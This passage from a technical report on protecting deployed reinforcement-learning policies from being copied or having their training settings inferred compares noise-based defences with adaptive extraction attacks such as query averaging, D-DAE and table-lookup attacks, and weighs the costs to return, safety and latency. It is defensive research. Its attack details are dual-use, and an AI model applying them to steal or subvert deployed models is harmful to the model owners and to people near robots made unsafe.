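| 11 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 21 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

If the agent takes its preferred action in a state 50% of the time, the majority answer is a coin toss however often the attacker asks, so the attacker can't learn which action the policy prefers. But half of the agent's decisions in that state are then wrong. Below 50%, the attacker can identify the preferred action again. At 30%, the majority of 11 answers is wrong 92% of the time, so an attacker who knows the defence picks the rarer action and is right 92% of the time. The owner has lost more return than at 50% and hidden less. Just above 50%, averaging still works but takes more queries, with about 200 needed at 55% for the attacker to be right 92%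 of the time.

Averaging also helps an attacker with configuration inference. In the earlier made-up example of two learning rates, noise at 0.7 cut the odds after one push to the left from 4.5 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. If the majority of 11 pushes goes left, the odds rise back to 3.4 to 1.

An attacker with unlimited queries can recover the average answer of a randomised defence, so the defence is no better than a fixed one that returns this average. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore leaves randomised defences out of its analysis.

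Real attackers may need many more queries than in the two-action example. *ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) tested averaging against a defence for graph neural networks, which make predictions about members of a network, such as users or articles. The defence adds more noise as a user's queries become more varied. Attackers who repeated each query up to 200 times gained almost nothing. At 1,000 repeats the copy improved, but even at 2,000 its accuracy was about 14% below that of a copy made without the defence.

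Xu and colleagues suggest giving the same query the same noise every time. For a policy, the owner could compute the random choice from the state and a secret key. As with stored answers, the attacker can get around this by changing the state slightly. The owner can prevent that by using the same choice for all similar states, but then the agent plays the wrong action over a whole region of states.

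Fixed noise also gives the attacker a fixed policy to copy, and as with CRoP, an exact copy gets as much reward as the defended original. The noise still varies between states, so an attacker who wants the configuration can average over many states instead of repeated visits to one, as a classifier trained on long records already does. Fixed noise may also lower the agent's reward more than fresh noise does. If the agent takes a wrong turn and later returns to the same state, fresh noise gives it another chance, but fixed noise makes it repeat the mistake, perhaps for the rest of the episode.

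An attacker who only watches the policy may never see the same state twice. Someone filming a delivery robot can't put it back in front of the same pedestrian, and camera images almost never repeat exactly. The attacker can still average the policy's actions over similar states, which is roughly what a network does when it learns from noisy examples, but this needs more data and fails where similar states require different actions. The owner should therefore report separate results for attackers who watch and attackers who query.

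### Adaptive attacks on defences against copying

Researchers have mostly used adaptive attacks to copy supervised models, where the defence disturbs the confidence scores that accompany each answer. *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that removes these disturbances before training the copy. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025), which tested its own watermark against this attack, reports that D-DAE trains a small network to undo the disturbance, using 1,000,000 examples from 20 shadow models. *Augmenting Model Extraction Attacks Against Disruption-Based Defenses* (2024) describes a similar framework that first infers from the outputs which defence is running. This framework raised the accuracy of copies by up to 82.42% against four defences. The choice of defence is part of the owner's configuration, so detecting it is a form of configuration inference.

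Tang and colleagues built a stronger attack, which assumes that the attacker can also run the defence. The attacker applies the defence to many possible clean answers and stores the results in a table. When the attacker receives a disturbed answer, they look up all the clean answers whose stored results are close to it and average them. The figures below are for a bird species classifier that is itself right about 82% of the time. The last column gives the best of twelve attacks.

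| Defence | Copy's accuracy, ordinary attack | Copy's accuracy, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Scores chosen to misdirect the copy's training (MAD) | 49.9% | 71.2% |
| False answers to unusual queries | 52.1% | 71.6% |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| Scores chosen to maximise the copy's error (ModelGuard-W) | 32.1% | 67.7% |
| One shared answer for similar scores (ModelGuard-S) | 53.0% | 55.6% |
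| Most likely species only | 49.1% | 53.3% |

ModelGuard-W looks best against the ordinary attack but is one of the weaker defences against an attacker who adapts. The two defences that remain effective discard information by mapping many clean answers to the same output, so the attacker can't tell which was the real one. No single attack was the strongest against every defence. D-DAE raised the copy's accuracy against MAD to 60.9%, but against ModelGuard-W it did worse than the ordinary attack.

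The gap is larger still for QUEEN, a defence that tracks how much of the model's input range a user has covered and then returns scores designed to make the copy's training go backwards (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, *QUEEN*, 2024). In tests on a classifier of small photographs with ten classes, the ordinary attack produced a copy that was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Tang and colleagues' attack produced one that was right 84.2% of the time, against 87.4% with no defence. Even an attacker who ignored the scores and kept only the most likely class got 81.2%. The defence lowered the accuracy of the owner's model by 2.7 points and that of the best copy by 3.2.

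These results apply only indirectly to policies. Wu and colleagues note that deployed reinforcement-learning models typically expose only the chosen action, so their owners already use the defence in the last row of the bird table. To hide more, they have to change the actions themselves. The closest supervised tests are those in which the model returns only labels, and their results aren't encouraging. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested two defences that change a small fraction of an image classifier's answers, and in most cases the copy lost no more than 1% of its performance. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tested a defence that flips 10% of the predicted labels, much like taking random actions with ε at 0.1, and describes its attack as difficult to defend against even with that many labels flipped.

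Attackers can also adapt to detectors that look for unusual queries. *DiMEx* (2026) uses an image generator to produce natural-looking queries that defeat these detectors. The paper proposes a new detector that tracks how a user's queries change over time, and reports that it cuts the attack's success rate to 21.6%. To rely on this figure, an owner would need evidence that it holds against queries designed to evade the new detector.

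ADAGE did better than most defences in its adaptive tests. In one comparison, the copy was 88.5% accurate without a defence, and users got 89.9% accuracy on their own task. Plain noise strong enough to cut the copy's accuracy to 36.3% also cut the users' to 37.0%, whereas ADAGE held the copy to 36.9% and left users with 88.7%. An attacker who knew exactly how the defence divides up the network reached 55.2%, still far below the 87.3% reached without the defence. But ADAGE relies on honest users asking about only a small part of the network. A customer running a driving policy needs it in every kind of traffic, so the variety of queries wouldn't distinguish customers from attackers.

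The one recent test with reinforcement-learning policies is *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a similar environment, but can't query the policy. The attacker infers from the recordings what the robot is supposed to avoid, trains a stand-in for the policy, and uses both to alter the robot's sensor readings so that it does something unsafe. Contaminating the recordings to mislead the attacker gave inconsistent protection across five schemes, but training the policy to react less to altered readings reduced the harm. This experiment concerns the misuse of recorded behaviour, and the other tests concern copying. None of them tests the inference of training settings, so they don't show how an adaptive attacker would fare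 when those settings are defended.

### A case where noise seemed to help the attacker

Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024), in *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, found that noise can be worse than no noise. Their setting differs from a deployed policy's in almost every respect. The target was a traffic-sign classifier, and the attacker was a program trained by reinforcement learning to make the classifier misread a sign. The attacker changed one pixel at a time, up to 32, losing a point for each change and gaining ten if the classifier got the sign wrong.

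The experiment compared four interfaces, which returned the label alone, the label with its confidence, the confidences for all classes, or the label's true confidence with random numbers for the other classes. For each of the three classifiers tested, the attacker's final success rate, averaged over all 43 kinds of sign, differed by 1–2% between interfaces. The rates were about 73%, 74% and 83% for the three classifiers. The random numbers slowed the attacker at first but gave no lasting protection.

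For seven combinations of sign and classifier, the attacker did best with the noisy interface. In the most extreme case, the success rate was up to 30% higher than with the label alone and 16–17% higher than with the other interfaces. This is odd because the noisy interface contains no more real information than the label with its confidence. Bakos and colleagues think the noise acted as useful variety in the attacker's training, especially for signs with visually noisy images. The result could also be chance, because they used one fixed set of random seeds, reinforcement learning results often vary a lot between seeds, and some of the 129 combinations will stand out anyway. The study is a reason to test noise before relying on it, but it doesn't show that random actions would help anyone infer a training setting.

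### What to count as the cost

Reporting a defence's effect as a percentage of the mean return can be misleading. If the policy scores 100 and a trivial one scores 90, a defence that lowers the score to 95 removes half of the improvement from training, although the score falls by only 5%. Where rewards are negative, as in the ensemble's grid experiment, the loss is clearer in steps, minutes or money.

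The mean return also hides rare, large losses. A defence that halves the return in one episode out of fifty lowers the mean by 1%, the same as one that takes 1% off every episode. CRoP's loss bound does not rule out such losses, because it limits only the expected loss. The owner should also report the average return over the worst 5% of episodes and the return from the least favourable starting point.

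Defences differ in how much training they need. Random actions need no new training if the Q-values already exist, an ensemble of two needs about twice the usual training, and QUEEN trains a set of extra models to predict how a copy would learn. Testing a defence that changes the training also requires training new shadow models, which would take another 875 hours by the earlier estimate.

A robot that makes 20 decisions a second has 50 milliseconds for each. If the policy takes 20 milliseconds, a defence that triples the computing time, as antidistillation sampling roughly did on school maths problems, raises that to 60 and misses the deadline. ADAGE added only 1% to 3.4% to the running time. In control tasks, the slowest decisions matter more than the average one, because a late braking command may be as bad as a wrong one.

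Harm to people or equipment needs its own measure because it may not appear in the return. Fan and colleagues measure reward and safety cost separately, and they cite earlier studies in which policies under attack became unsafe without losing reward. They also report violations per step. If a crash ends the episode early, total violations can fall even though the robot has become more dangerous.

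Even very rare harm adds up when a policy makes many decisions. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour. If a defence replaces 10% of them and one replacement in a million causes a collision, the robot will collide about once every 139 hours. *Attackers Can Do Better* describes disturbing a model's outputs as infeasible in safety-critical settings. The owner could turn the defence off wherever an inferior action might be dangerous, but an attacker who repeats queries would see which states have no noise and infer what the policy is meant to avoid.

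### A made-up choice between two defences

Suppose the owner of a warehouse robot wants to hide which of five equally likely algorithms trained it. The figures here are invented. Defence A chooses at random between actions that the policy rates almost equally, and defence B trains the policy with a penalty for actions that reveal the algorithm. The attacker's accuracy figures have a margin of error of 5 percentage points, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

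| Policy | Mean return | Mean of the worst 5% of episodes | Accuracy, old classifier | Accuracy, retrained, watching only | Accuracy, retrained, chosen and repeated states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 80 | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| A | 97 | 76 | 30% | 55% | 78% |
| Plain noise with A's return | 97 | 70 | 50% | 72% | 80% |
| B | 92 | 74 | 45% | 45% | 48% |
| Plain noise with B's return | 92 | 55 | 35% | 60% | 74% |

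With the old classifier, A looks better than B on both measures. But if outsiders can query the robot, A hides no more than plain noise does, within the margin of error. B still hides far more than plain noise does at the same return.

Whether B is worth using depends on how much exposure would cost the owner. Suppose each point of return earns $10,000 a year, so B costs $80,000 a year. It lowers the chance of a correct inference from 85% to 48%, a reduction of 37 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if exposure would cost more than 80,000 / 0.37, or about $216,000 a year. Below that, the owner does better to deploy the robot without a defence. A costs $30,000 a year and lowers the chance by only 7 percentage points, so it breaks even at about $429,000 a year, and at that level B is already the better choice.

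The choice changes if outsiders can only watch the policy. Defence A then lowers the attacker's accuracy by 25 points and pays for itself once exposure would cost $120,000 a year. Moving from A to B costs another $50,000 and lowers accuracy by a further 10 points, which is worthwhile only if exposure would cost more than $500,000 a year.
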